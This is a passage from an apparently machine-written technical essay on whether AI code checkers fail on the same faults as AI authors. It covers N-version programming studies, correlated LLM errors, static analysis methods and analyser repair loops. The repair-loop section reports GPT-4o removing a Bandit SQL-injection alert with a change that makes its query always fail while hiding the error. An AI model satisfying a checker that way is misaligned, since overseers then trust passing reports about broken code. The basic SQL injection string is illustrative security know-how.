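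Adding versions to a vote also makes a wrong majority more likely on any input where more than half of all possible programs fail. Eckhardt and Lee calculated the probability of failure for a distribution of difficulty that seemed reasonable to them and included no such inputs. It took 17 versions to bring that probability below one in a billion, compared with five if the versions were assumed to fail independently.

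### What a different method can change

Eckhardt and Lee draw all versions from the same population. Littlewood and Miller dropped that restriction in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If teams use different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing, an input may be hard under method A and easy under method B. Each method then has its own difficulty, and the variance turns into a covariance:

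```
P(both fail) = (average of dA)·(average of dB) + covariance of dA and dB
```

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when B tends to succeed where A fails, and the pair then does better than independence would predict.

This is the best theoretical argument for a checker that works unlike its author. Each task is equally difficult for two runs of one model, so the covariance of their difficulties is a variance, which can't be negative, and their failures can at best be independent. A different method could do better. For example, Lint's sort makes it trivial for a program to compare hundreds of function calls with definitions in other files, a tedious job in which a person will overlook some of them.

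However, the theory doesn't show that any particular checker achieves this. Littlewood and colleagues (2001) see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application, and expect correlations to be positive in most cases. They also point out that a very different method can still be a poor choice if it is so unreliable that it often fails on the other method's hard cases as well as its own.

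Three of these researchers had already applied the theory to checking programs as well as writing them. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) defines difficulty as the probability that a checking method misses a given fault. Its data come from an experiment in which computer science students looked for faults in two simulated railway signalling programs. Each program had eight planted faults, modelled on real ones from signalling contractors. Twenty-seven students read the code, which is static checking by hand, and 36 tested it. One can use the share of students who missed each fault to calculate what two people working separately would miss.

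| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| A reader and a tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| A reader and a tester, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The covariance between reading and testing was slightly positive for the first program (0.004) and negative for the second (−0.038). In the second program, 94% of testers but only 15% of readers missed one fault, while 28% of testers and 81% of readers missed another. Pairing reading with testing missed the fewest faults in both programs, so a second method can help even if its failures aren't independent of the first's. But eight faults per program is a small sample, and the two covariances differ in sign.

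Part of the advantage of mixing reading and testing follows from the mathematics. If two readers would miss as many faults as two testers, a reader and a tester will always miss fewer than either pair, unless each fault is as hard to find by reading as by testing. But if one method is much better than the other, using it twice can work better than combining the two.

### 27 students and 48 coding agents

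By the 1980s, engineers were relying on independence between programs. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Some researchers proposed testing safety software by running two versions on many inputs and accepting every output on which they agreed. This method works only if the two versions rarely make the same mistake.

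*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that receives radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions and determines whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program.

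Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, in some cases with eight failing on the same input. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. Ambiguity in the specification is unlikely to explain all the shared failures, since Knight and Leveson had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

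Groups of three programs that voted on the answer were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with language models in place of the students. It combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program from the original specification. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and stronger ones now exist. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 tests, and 27 of these made no mistake on a million inputs.

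The other 21 did not fail independently. On 429 inputs, at least two of them failed together, whereas the expected number would be 115.36 if programs with the same individual failure rates failed independently. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Of these 121 pairs, 87 were from different agents and 81 were in different languages. Switching to another company's agent, or from Python to Rust, often did not change which inputs caused failures.

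Most of the shared failures come from one geometry problem. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost on a line. A circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains all three, but the circle through them has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't.

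### Hard passages and ambiguous ones

Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis only partly supports this. The circle condition is clear enough, but the formula that first comes to mind is wrong. Two other conditions, about angles, are ambiguous. A program can compare the angle with a threshold slightly below 180 degrees, or compare 360 degrees minus the angle with a threshold slightly above 180. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification also requires a comparison function that treats nearly equal numbers as equal, which sometimes makes the two versions give different results. The reference program used the first version and some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the second, so the experiment counted those programs as failures.

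A checker can find a mistake in a hard passage of a specification by working out the answer in another way, or by trying three points that lie nearly on a line. But an ambiguous passage has no right answer until somebody decides what the text means. A checker that reads the same text may choose the author's interpretation and approve the code. If it chooses a different one, it raises an alarm that only the people who wanted the program can settle. A different method of checking therefore gives little protection against an ambiguous specification.

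### How much voting gained

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. They take this as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. The evidence is weaker than it looks because much of the improvement comes from outvoting one bad program, which had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each.

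Of the single programs, 56% had no failures, compared with 68% of the groups of three. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures and never had more than 419. Voting therefore tended to remove all the failures unless two of the three programs had made the same mistake, in which case nearly all the failures from that mistake remained.

That experiment used only one specification and one program per configuration, and the models may have seen the problem in their training data. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. The study excluded problems that were too easy or too hard to produce varied failures, and programs that failed three basic tests. A program or group counted as reliable on a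 problem only if it passed every test.

They compare the gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have brought:

```
                            reliability with voting − reliability alone
redundancy effectiveness = ---------------------------------------------
                            reliability if independent − reliability alone
```

Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. The effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, which implies that five independent programs would have reached about 0.95. Groups from a single model did much worse.

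| Programs in the group | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model therefore helps most, and rewording the prompt hardly helps. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs. But effectiveness measures only what voting adds. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and no combination was more reliable. A team that can identify its best model may do better using it alone than combining its votes with those of weaker models.

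Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, than on ordinary tests. Nogueira and colleagues measure overlap as the number of standard deviations by which shared failures exceed the expected number, and report an average of 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Part of that rise occurs because the measure grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases. These figures convert to correlations of roughly 0.7 and 0.8, which are far from zero, but they apply to programs that were already partly wrong, so they don't belong in the formula for the 100 faults.

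Even programs that fail on different inputs can share a mistake. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs. For one problem, about which values on a grid are connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Counting shared failures would make these programs look more diverse than they are. The underlying fault is probably what matters for a checker, because a reviewer who also thinks the size of the grid is enough will approve all 34.

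### The same wrong answer

Two programs can fail on the same input but give different outputs, and comparing the outputs then shows that at least one program is wrong. Similarly, a reviewer who gets the expected result wrong, but in a different way from the author, will still object to the faulty code, though for a bad reason. Shared failures are dangerous when both arrive at the same wrong answer, because there is then no disagreement to reveal the error.

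Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They used published answers from 71 models on one leaderboard, HELM, and 349 on another, run by Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong on a HELM question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly have more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer also gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related.

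Accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even after allowing for company and, where known, architecture and size. This seems to conflict with Nogueira and colleagues, who found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. The two studies measure different things, which may explain the conflict. In the contest problems, weak models shared simple faults, such as a loop too slow to finish in time, and strong models avoided them. The multiple-choice questions that two accurate models both get wrong may mostly be those with one very tempting wrong option. It would be rash to assume that better models' errors will be either more or less independent.

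Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, marking other models' answers against the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had given the same one. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. This method doesn't examine the reasoning behind an answer, so a reviewer reading code might do better.

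The models in that study are now old, but the pattern appeared again in at least one later test. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### From two authors to an author and a checker

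Apart from the railway experiment, these studies measure whether two authors, or two models answering the same question, fail together. They don't measure whether a checker misses an author's fault, so applying their results to checkers is an assumption. A model that would have written the wrong circle formula may still detect the error in someone else's program, and one that would have written the right formula may approve the wrong one because it is familiar. In Hamdi and colleagues' experiment, skill at writing programs was a poor predictor of skill at testing them, and shared mistakes in writing may likewise be a poor predictor of shared mistakes in checking.

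The inference is even weaker for a fixed analyser, because the analyser has never written a program whose failures one could compare with the author's. It either always finds a particular fault or always misses it, so running it twice finds nothing new. In the theory, each fault therefore has a difficulty of 0 or 1. The analyser's correlation with the author depends on which faults the author leaves in the code. If most of these are of a kind that its rules don't cover, it will miss them however differently it works from the author.

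A direct measurement requires faulty programs written by several authors for the same tasks. If a checker misses more of one author's faults than of the others', the checker and that author have something in common. The experiment also needs correct programs, as in Cuadron and Gupta's design, to distinguish shared errors from general leniency towards an author. Verifier gain, the measure Lu and colleagues use, cannot separate these two effects because it combines the checker's skill, leniency and overlap with the author in a single number.

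The railway study includes some evidence about authors and checkers, though only human ones. Signalling engineers use a rule to translate a train's route on a track plan into a machine-readable label. According to Littlewood and colleagues (2000), engineers made mistakes with these labels both when writing them and when independently checking the work of others. In the student experiment, readers missed 70% of the faults that involved such labels and 33% of the rest, while testers missed 29% and 55%. These figures are rough, because only four of the sixteen faults involved the labels. But they are consistent with the idea that a checker who has to apply the same rule as the author finds it hard in the same places, while a checker who runs the program does not.

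## How a fixed analyser reaches a verdict, and which faults it cannot see

A fixed analyser's method is open to inspection, and from the method one can work out which faults it will miss.

Take a made-up online shop that wants to give 10% off to customers who have already placed at least ten orders. A model writes this Python function for it:

```
1  def amount_due(request, cursor, total):
2      user = request.GET["user"]
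3      query = "SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE customer = '%s'" % user
4      cursor.execute(query)
5      past_orders = cursor.fetchone()[0]
6      if past_orders < 10:
7          total = totl * 0.9
8      return total
```

Line 2 takes the customer's name from the web request, lines 3 to 5 ask the database how many orders that customer has placed, and the rest works out the price. Line 7 misspells `total` as `totl`. Line 3 pastes whatever the visitor typed into a database query, so a visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` gets a count of everybody's orders, and a more hostile one could try to delete them. Programmers call this attack *SQL injection*, after SQL, the language of the query. The comparison on line 6 is the wrong way round, so customers with fewer than ten orders get the discount.

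Python reports the misspelling only when line 7 runs. A test with a customer who has twenty orders never gets that far.

### Tree, names and types

The analyser begins by *parsing*, which turns the text into a tree of nested parts. Line 7 becomes:

```
assignment
    target:  total
    value:   multiplication
                 left:   totl
                 right:  0.9
```

Parsing does not catch the misspelling, because Python's grammar allows any name in that position. A parser rejects only text that breaks the grammar, so it should raise a false alarm only if it is older than the language version it reads. Meyer complained about this kind of drift in Lint. Parsing also takes very little time. In *Try-Mopsa*, Monat (2025) timed Mopsa, a research analyser for C and Python, on toy examples. Parsing and all later steps together took between 0.08 and 0.15 seconds on the Python examples.

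Next the analyser links each name to the place that gives it a value. `total` leads back to line 1 and `user` to line 2, but `totl` has no such place. Ruff, a widely used Python checker, reports names like this under its rule *undefined-name (F821)*. The check is fast because it only looks names up. A user quoted on the download page of an early Ruff release ran Ruff on a whole codebase in 0.4 seconds, whereas Pylint, an older checker, took about 2.5 minutes on the largest module alone, which had 250,000 lines. The rule can raise false alarms if a program creates some names while running, or if the user has set the wrong Python version and the checker does not recognise a newer built-in function.

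The rule can easily miss a mistake. If the author had written `totl = total * 0.9`, Python would have created a new variable called `totl`, and the function would have returned the full price. Every name would have been defined, so finding the mistake would have taken a different rule, one that flags unused variables.

The analyser can also check types, for instance that nobody multiplies a customer's name by 0.9. Python does not require authors to state types, so the analyser may have to work them out. *Static Type Analysis by Abstract Interpretation of Python Programs* (Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné, 2020) describes an analysis that does this for programs of a few thousand lines, with help from Typeshed, a collection of type descriptions for Python's libraries. But checking types doesn't expose the other two faults in `amount_due`, because the query is a piece of text, as `execute` expects,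 and line 6 compares two numbers.

### Code that looks like a fault

A pattern rule searches the tree for constructions that often cause trouble. For example, *B608*, a rule in the Python security checker Bandit, looks for SQL-like text that the program assembles from parts, such as the text on line 3.

The rule doesn't trace where `user` came from. It would still flag line 3 if the variable always held a fixed word that the programmer had typed in, which would be a false alarm. Bandit therefore gives such alerts low confidence, but raises it to medium if the program passes the assembled text to `execute`, as in `cursor.execute("SELECT %s FROM derp;" % var)`.

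Pattern rules run quickly because they need little more than a walk through the tree, but they leave the user to sort through the alerts. More elaborate rules avoid some of that sorting. In Semgrep, a checker for many languages, search rules can detect that a variable always holds the same constant and can match a function by its full name or a shortened one.

### Following the visitor's text to the database

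*Taint analysis* follows untrusted data through the program. A rule lists the *sources* where such data enters, the *sinks* where it would do harm, and the *sanitisers* that make it harmless on the way. By default, Semgrep assumes that taint spreads through assignments, operators and function calls. Suppose a rule makes `request.GET` a source and `cursor.execute` a sink:

| Line | Step | Tainted variables |
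|---|---|---|
| 2 | A value from the source goes into `user` | `user` |
| 3 | The `%` operator puts `user` into the query | `user`, `query` |
| 4 | `query` reaches the sink | alert |

The alert includes this path, so the programmer can check it. The path is better evidence than a pattern match because it shows a route from the visitor to the database. If `user` held a fixed word, the analyser would find no source and raise no alert.

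The usual fix is to pass the name separately, as in `cursor.execute("... WHERE customer = %s", [user])`, and let the database library insert it safely. The visitor's text still reaches `execute`, but as the second argument, so the rule must specify that only the first argument is dangerous, or it will also flag the correct code. CodeQL's ready-made taint rule for this fault, *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, is rated "high" for precision, but the rating is not a measured share of true alerts.

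Taint analysis also misses faults, often because a rule lacks some fact about a library. If a program puts the visitor's text into a Python set and later takes an element out, Semgrep loses track of the text unless someone has added to the rule that `s.add(x)` puts `x` into `s`. The defaults for nested calls also cause both missed faults and false alarms. Semgrep treats everything inside a call to a sanitiser as clean, so it raises no alert for `sanitize(sink(x))`, although the dangerous call runs before the sanitiser. It treats everything inside a source as tainted, so it raises an alert for `source(sink(x))` even if `x` is harmless. A rule can switch off either default.

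Following data through more of a program takes more computing resources. The basic version of Semgrep follows data only within one function, so it would not recognise the visitor's text if `amount_due` received it from a caller. The paid version can follow data between functions in the same file at almost the same speed. Analysis across files works for only some languages, and the developers recommend at least 8 gigabytes of memory per processor core for it.

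### Why some mistakes are unavoidable

Better engineering can remove many of these errors but not all of them. The reason is a result from the 1930s, Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will finish or run forever. This is the *halting problem*. Suppose somebody had written a function `halts(program, data)` that always gave the right answer. Then one could write:

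```
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
```

The function `contrary` runs forever if the program it receives would finish when given its own text, and finishes otherwise. When `contrary` is given its own text, it runs forever if `halts` returns "true" and finishes if `halts` returns "false". Either answer is wrong, so no such `halts` can exist.

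The difficulty spreads to questions that seem to have nothing to do with halting. Take any program `p` that contains no unsafe database query, and add one after it:

```
def t():
    p()
    run_unsafe_query()
```

The unsafe query runs if and only if `p` finishes. An analyser that could always tell whether a program will run an unsafe query could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Henry Gordon Rice proved the general version in 1951. By *Rice's theorem*, no analyser can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, unless the property is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do. Lint's inability to recognise functions that never return was an early example of this limit.

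The theorem applies to a program's behaviour, not its text. It is easy to decide whether a program contains the word `totl` and whether anything in the file defines that name. Ruff checks for this kind of textual fault instead of trying to decide whether the program will ever crash on the name, which is harder. If the misspelling is in a branch that never runs, Ruff flags a name that will never cause a crash, though few programmers would object to the alert.

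Patrick Cousot, who developed much of the theory with Radhia Cousot in the 1970s, explains in *Abstract Interpretation* that an automatic tool must fail on some programs, and that it can do so by running forever, missing faults or raising false alarms. An analyser is *sound* for a class of faults if it never misses one, and *complete* if it never raises a false alarm. Either is easy to achieve alone, since an analyser that flags every line is sound and one that flags nothing is complete. Ruff, Bandit and Semgrep are neither, which is a reasonable choice for tools meant to find common mistakes quickly.

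### Covering every run at once

A sound analyser has to account for every run of the program, and there are usually far too many to try. *Abstract interpretation* replaces exact values with descriptions that cover all the possible ones, such as a range. The analyser works through the program and updates these descriptions at each statement. A count of orders can't be negative, so after line 5 of `amount_due` the description of `past_orders` is "0 or more". On line 7, inside the `if`, it is "0 to 9". A description must include every value that can occur, though it may also include some that never do. If none of the values described causes an error, no run of the program will cause one.

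Loops need an extra step because the analysis might otherwise never end. If a loop keeps adding 1 to a counter that starts at 1, the counter's range grows from "1" to "1 to 2" to "1 to 3", and so on. The analyser therefore replaces the growing range with a broader one, such as "1 or more", and checks that another round of the loop does not change it. This step, called *widening*, makes the analysis finish but leaves a less precise description.

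Vague descriptions cause false alarms. The web page for Astrée, a sound analyser for C from a laboratory in Paris, has an example that comes down to two lines:

```
B = (X == 0);
if (!B) { Y = 1 / X; }
```

The program divides by `X` only if `B` is false, and `B` is false only if `X` is not zero, so the code is safe. But an analyser that describes each variable separately records only that `X` is 0 or more and that `B` is true or false, so it cannot rule out a division by zero and raises an alert. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée discovers the connection between the two variables and prints no warning. Tracking every such connection would take too much computation, because control programs have thousands of true-or-false variables and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Much of the skill in building an analyser is choosing which connections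 to track.

General-purpose sound analysers typically raise false alarms on 10–20% of a C program's basic operations, by the École Normale Supérieure's estimate. Even 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. The analyser Astrée raised none on the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340. In November 2003, it took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC to prove that those 132,000 lines of C could not cause a run-time error, such as a division by zero or a read past the end of an array. This was possible partly because Astrée's developers had built in knowledge of control software, and because it accepts only programs that do not use recursion (functions that call themselves) or request memory while running.

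Python is harder to analyse. The Python analysis that Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné (2020) describe is sound unless the program uses recursion or one of a few other features, such as `eval`, which runs text as code. The analyser detects these features and reports that its guarantee no longer holds. Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné (2021) later tested real libraries with a few thousand lines of C and Python, and the tests took a few minutes. But many Python projects are a hundred times larger, and their developers have to use checkers that may miss faults.

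Because Astrée is sound, an empty report means that the program has no run-time errors of the kinds Astrée covers, provided that the analyser itself has no bug. Lint isn't sound, so a program could still contain any fault when Lint printed nothing. Astrée's guarantee doesn't cover whether the program does what it should, such as making the aircraft climb when the pilot pulls back on the stick.

A sound analyser would also flag line 2 of `amount_due`, which fails if the web request contains no `user`. This is a real fault if such requests can arrive, but a false alarm if the page that sends the requests always includes a name. The function's code alone is not enough to determine which.

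### A discount that would be right in another shop

None of these steps produces an alert about the comparison on line 6, because the names exist, the types match, no untrusted text reaches a dangerous call, and both branches can run.

The reason is a missing fact about the shop, not Rice's theorem. A second shop might give 10% off to new customers, defined as those with fewer than ten orders, and line 6 would be correct for that shop. An analyser given only the code gets the same text from both shops and must return the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them, even with unlimited computing power. Cousot defines verification as a proof that a program satisfies its specification, and here the analyser has only the program.

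The other two faults don't have this problem, because no shop wants its program to read a name that doesn't exist or let visitors rewrite its database queries. A checker's makers can write these requirements once and apply them to every program, but only this shop can supply its discount policy.

Once somebody supplies it, a fixed analyser can use it. If someone adds `assert past_orders >= 10` just before line 7, the range analysis finds the fault, because `past_orders` is between 0 and 9 there and the assertion always fails. Both Astrée and Mopsa check assertions of this kind. But if the author model has misread the policy and writes the assertion itself, it will probably write `past_orders < 10`, and the analyser will confirm that the code does what its author intended.

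### What was wrong with 212 model-written patches

Real changes to C programs show how often each sort of fault occurs. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, April 2026) tested three models on 212 small bug fixes and new features from the history of eight open-source projects. For each change, a model received the old file and a description of the change, and had one attempt. The researchers ran the Clang static analyser on the results, then the projects' own tests where these existed, and finally compared every patch by hand with the human version.

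| | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder | Ministral3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the model | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
| Did not compile or could not run the tests (of 157 with tests) | 14 (8.9%) | 59 (37.6%) | 40 (25.5%) |
| Passed the tests | 124 | 77 | 84 |
| Correct on inspection (of all 212) | 69 | 48 | 34 |

These models are far behind those of late 2026. Qwen3-Coder and Ministral3 were also small versions running on a laptop, and Qwen3-Coder returned empty or incomplete code for 44 changes. Current coding agents compile their code and read the error messages before submitting it, so the second row of the table is weak evidence about current models, though the kinds of fault are more informative.

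Of the 159 problems that the analysis found in GPT-4o's code, 31 were undeclared names like `totl` and 40 were errors of syntax or meaning that a compiler rejects. The human-written versions had neither, since the projects would not have accepted code with such errors. They did have 61 other problems, including 23 possible uses of a null pointer (an address that points to nothing), compared with 18 in GPT-4o's code. Some of these may be false alarms, but the comparison doesn't show that models are worse than people at everything an analyser checks.

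Inspection by hand turned up a different set of faults. I​n GPT-4o's case, 143 of the 212 patches were wrong:

| What was wrong with GPT-4o's patch | Patches |
|---|---|
| Attempted the change but got it wrong | 76 |
| Used names that nothing declared | 29 |
| Changed nothing | 15 |
| Fixed the fault in some places but not others | 14 |
| Deleted unrelated code | 9 |

These categories cover all the patches, not only those that passed the tests, but many of the wrong ones must have passed. Of GPT-4o's patches, 124 passed, but only 60 of its correct patches were for projects that had tests, so at least 64 of the 124 were wrong. In FFmpeg, a large audio and video program, GPT-4o passed the tests on all 56 changes that had them, yet Chong and colleagues judged only 10 of its 75 patches correct. Developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so the old tests pass whether or not the bug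 remains.

A patch that changes nothing is the extreme case of a fault the analyser cannot detect. It is wrong only because someone asked for a change. The program compiles and passes the tests as before, and the analyser reports nothing new.

One task contains both sorts of fault. A function in Collections-C, a library of data structures, was supposed to remove and return an element from a queue, but sometimes returned the wrong one. The human repair replaced `buffer[index]` with `buffer[p]`. C's rules allow both expressions, so the original bug resembles the misdirected discount. GPT-4o's attempted repair used a nonexistent field, `head`, and the compiler rejected it.

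Sometimes even the human-written code does not match its description. In jansson, a library for the JSON data format, a new function was described as returning 0 for anything that is not a JSON object. All three models followed the description, but the human code returns −1. An analyser that reads only the code cannot detect this mismatch or determine which value the developers intended.

### No reading of the task

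A fixed analyser does not interpret the task, so it can neither share the author's misunderstanding of it nor detect that misunderstanding. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, agents from different companies chose the same wrong formula for the smallest circle around three points. An analyser would not make that mistake, because it never tries to solve the geometry problem. It might warn of a possible division by zero when the points lie on a straight line, since no circle passes through all three. But once the author handles that case, the remaining arithmetic is legal, and the analyser passes every program that uses the wrong formula.

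The analyser is also not completely independent of the author, because whoever writes its rules can share the author's misconception. CodeQL's documentation includes a query that correctly passes the visitor's text separately but has quotation marks around the placeholder, `'%s'` instead of `%s`. A programmer might add them as a precaution, but most database libraries insert their own, and the extra pair makes the query vulnerable again. If the writer of a rule also believed that passing the text separately is always enough, the analyser would approve this code every time, whoever had written it.

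## What fixed analysers catch in AI-written code, and what happens when the model must satisfy them

We can work out from a fixed analyser's method which faults it must miss, but not how often models write them. Counting those faults requires a way to judge the code that doesn't depend on the analyser. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, had three models write Python programs for three benchmarks, scanned the programs with Semgrep and Bandit, and judged their security by other means. The models were DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two older Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 72 billion parameters.

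SecEvalPlus has 140 small tasks, each with functional tests and security tests. The study also used 84 tasks from BaxBench, which require whole web applications and are tested by running prepared exploits against the server. RiskyPy's 73 tasks include only those where Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution, so it favours analysers the most of the three. Another language model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the RiskyPy solutions were secure. Two experienced engineers who labelled 50 of the programs agreed with each other on only 33, and the model agreed with them on 74% and 72%. Its verdicts are therefore about as good as one engineer's opinion, and much weaker evidence than a successful exploit.

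### Alerts compared with attacks

The table covers only programs that worked, since a program that does nothing is trivially secure. Precision is the share of flagged programs that the oracle found insecure, and recall is the share of insecure programs with at least one alert. Both can overstate the analysers' performance, because an alert counts even if it concerns a different weakness from the one the oracle found.

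| Benchmark and model | Insecure | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 14B | 87.3% | 5.9% | 83.3% | 5.6% |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 72B | 81.1% | 5.4% | 80.0% | 5.3% |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
| BaxBench, Qwen 14B (12 programs) | 66.7% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| BaxBench, Qwen 72B | 61.2% | 37.3% | 68.0% | 41.5% |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
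| RiskyPy, Qwen 14B | 56.6% | 75.5% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen 72B | 58.0% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 81.0% |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% |

On SecEvalPlus, most of the working programs failed a security test. The analysers flagged only 4.2–5.6% of the programs that failed, so repairing every flagged program would still leave more than 94% of the insecure ones. Many of the weaknesses the benchmark targets, such as a missing check on who may read a record, leave no pattern in the code for a rule to match.

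Precision of 75–83% on the same benchmark sounds respectable until one compares it with the base rate, the share of all working programs that were insecure. If alerts landed on programs at random, precision would equal the base rate. How far it rises above that follows from two other columns of the table:

```
precision / base rate = recall / share of programs flagged
```

For DeepSeek on RiskyPy, the ratio is 93.8 / 89.6, or 1.05. The analysers flagged about 90 of the 96 insecure programs, but also about 99 of the 115 secure ones. On BaxBench, its ratio is below 1, so a flagged application was slightly less likely to be exploitable than an average one.

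Each benchmark has its own reason for a low ratio, so these figures don't show that alerts are worthless everywhere. RiskyPy was built from tasks on which analysers raise alerts, and an alert that nearly every program receives cannot separate good programs from bad. On SecEvalPlus the analysers flagged only about 33 programs across all models and runs. On BaxBench the most common alert concerns something that the task requires. Lunghi and colleagues chose the benchmarks to span this range and used standard rule sets unadjusted. Their figures fairly represent what a team gets if it runs two free analysers and treats the output as a verdict on security.

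### The repair loop

A team that has both a model and an analyser will soon think of connecting them. In a *repair loop*, the analyser's alerts go back to the author model:

1. The model writes a program.
2. The analyser scans it.
3. A controlling script adds the alerts to the next prompt, usually with the code.
4. The model writes a new version.
5. The analyser scans that version, and the loop ends when it raises no alerts or the budget runs out.

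None of these steps checks whether the program still does its job. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, added such a check to a loop for GPT-4o. Each round, the script picked a few alerts from Bandit and Pylint and marked them at the relevant lines. It favoured security alerts, which weighed 10 to 30 points each by severity, while any other alert weighed 3. It then scored the model's new version:

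```
fitness = −(total weight of the alerts)   if the program passes every test
fitness = −infinity                       otherwise
```

The script kept the new version if its fitness was at least as high as the old one's. If both versions failed the tests, it kept the one with the lower weight of alerts.

One of the paper's examples shows why a loop needs the tests. GPT-4o had written a function that counts the rows of a database table by pasting the table's name into the query, and Bandit reported a possible SQL injection. In the next version the query read `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?`, and the program passed the table's name separately. That is the usual repair for an injection, but SQLite accepts such placeholders only for values, not for table names. The change removes the injection, but the query now fails every time, and the function catches the error and prints a message without counting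 the rows. With a test that calls the function, the loop would reject this version if the previous one had passed. If the previous version had also failed some test, the tie-breaking rule would favour the broken repair because it has fewer alerts.

The share of programs with security alerts fell from over 40% to 13% within ten rounds. Bandit both guided the revisions and measured the result, so the drop shows that GPT-4o could satisfy Bandit. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by about ten points, but it could hardly have fallen, because the script never replaced a passing program with a failing one.

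### What the alerts added

Lunghi and colleagues avoided this circularity by using the separate oracles for the final evaluation. They tested several ways of using an analyser and compared them with a control, Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own program without one.

Two of the methods came from earlier research. FDSP gives the model Bandit's report, asks for several possible repairs and tries each until Bandit raises no alert. Another version uses Semgrep in place of Bandit. In PromSec, a neural network alters a graph of the program, and the language model rewrites the code to match. The model is not given Bandit's report, which is used only to choose the best version and decide when to stop.

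The other two methods, both new, intervene while the model is still writing. Semgrep scans the unfinished program after each line. In the Comment method, when Semgrep raises an alert, the script deletes the code back to the last comment describing a step and inserts a new comment, such as "I will avoid this issue", followed by Semgrep's message. In the Steering method, the script deletes the code from the flagged line onwards and adds the alert to the prompt, along with a recommended remedy that GPT-5.2 wrote in advance for each rule. The prompt gives the task priority, so the model may ignore a remedy that contradicts the task. If the same alert comes back, the model starts again from the first line.

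The table shows the share of tasks for which DeepSeek produced a program that both worked and was secure. It also shows the number of output tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces and a customer pays for) as a multiple of the number used in a single attempt.

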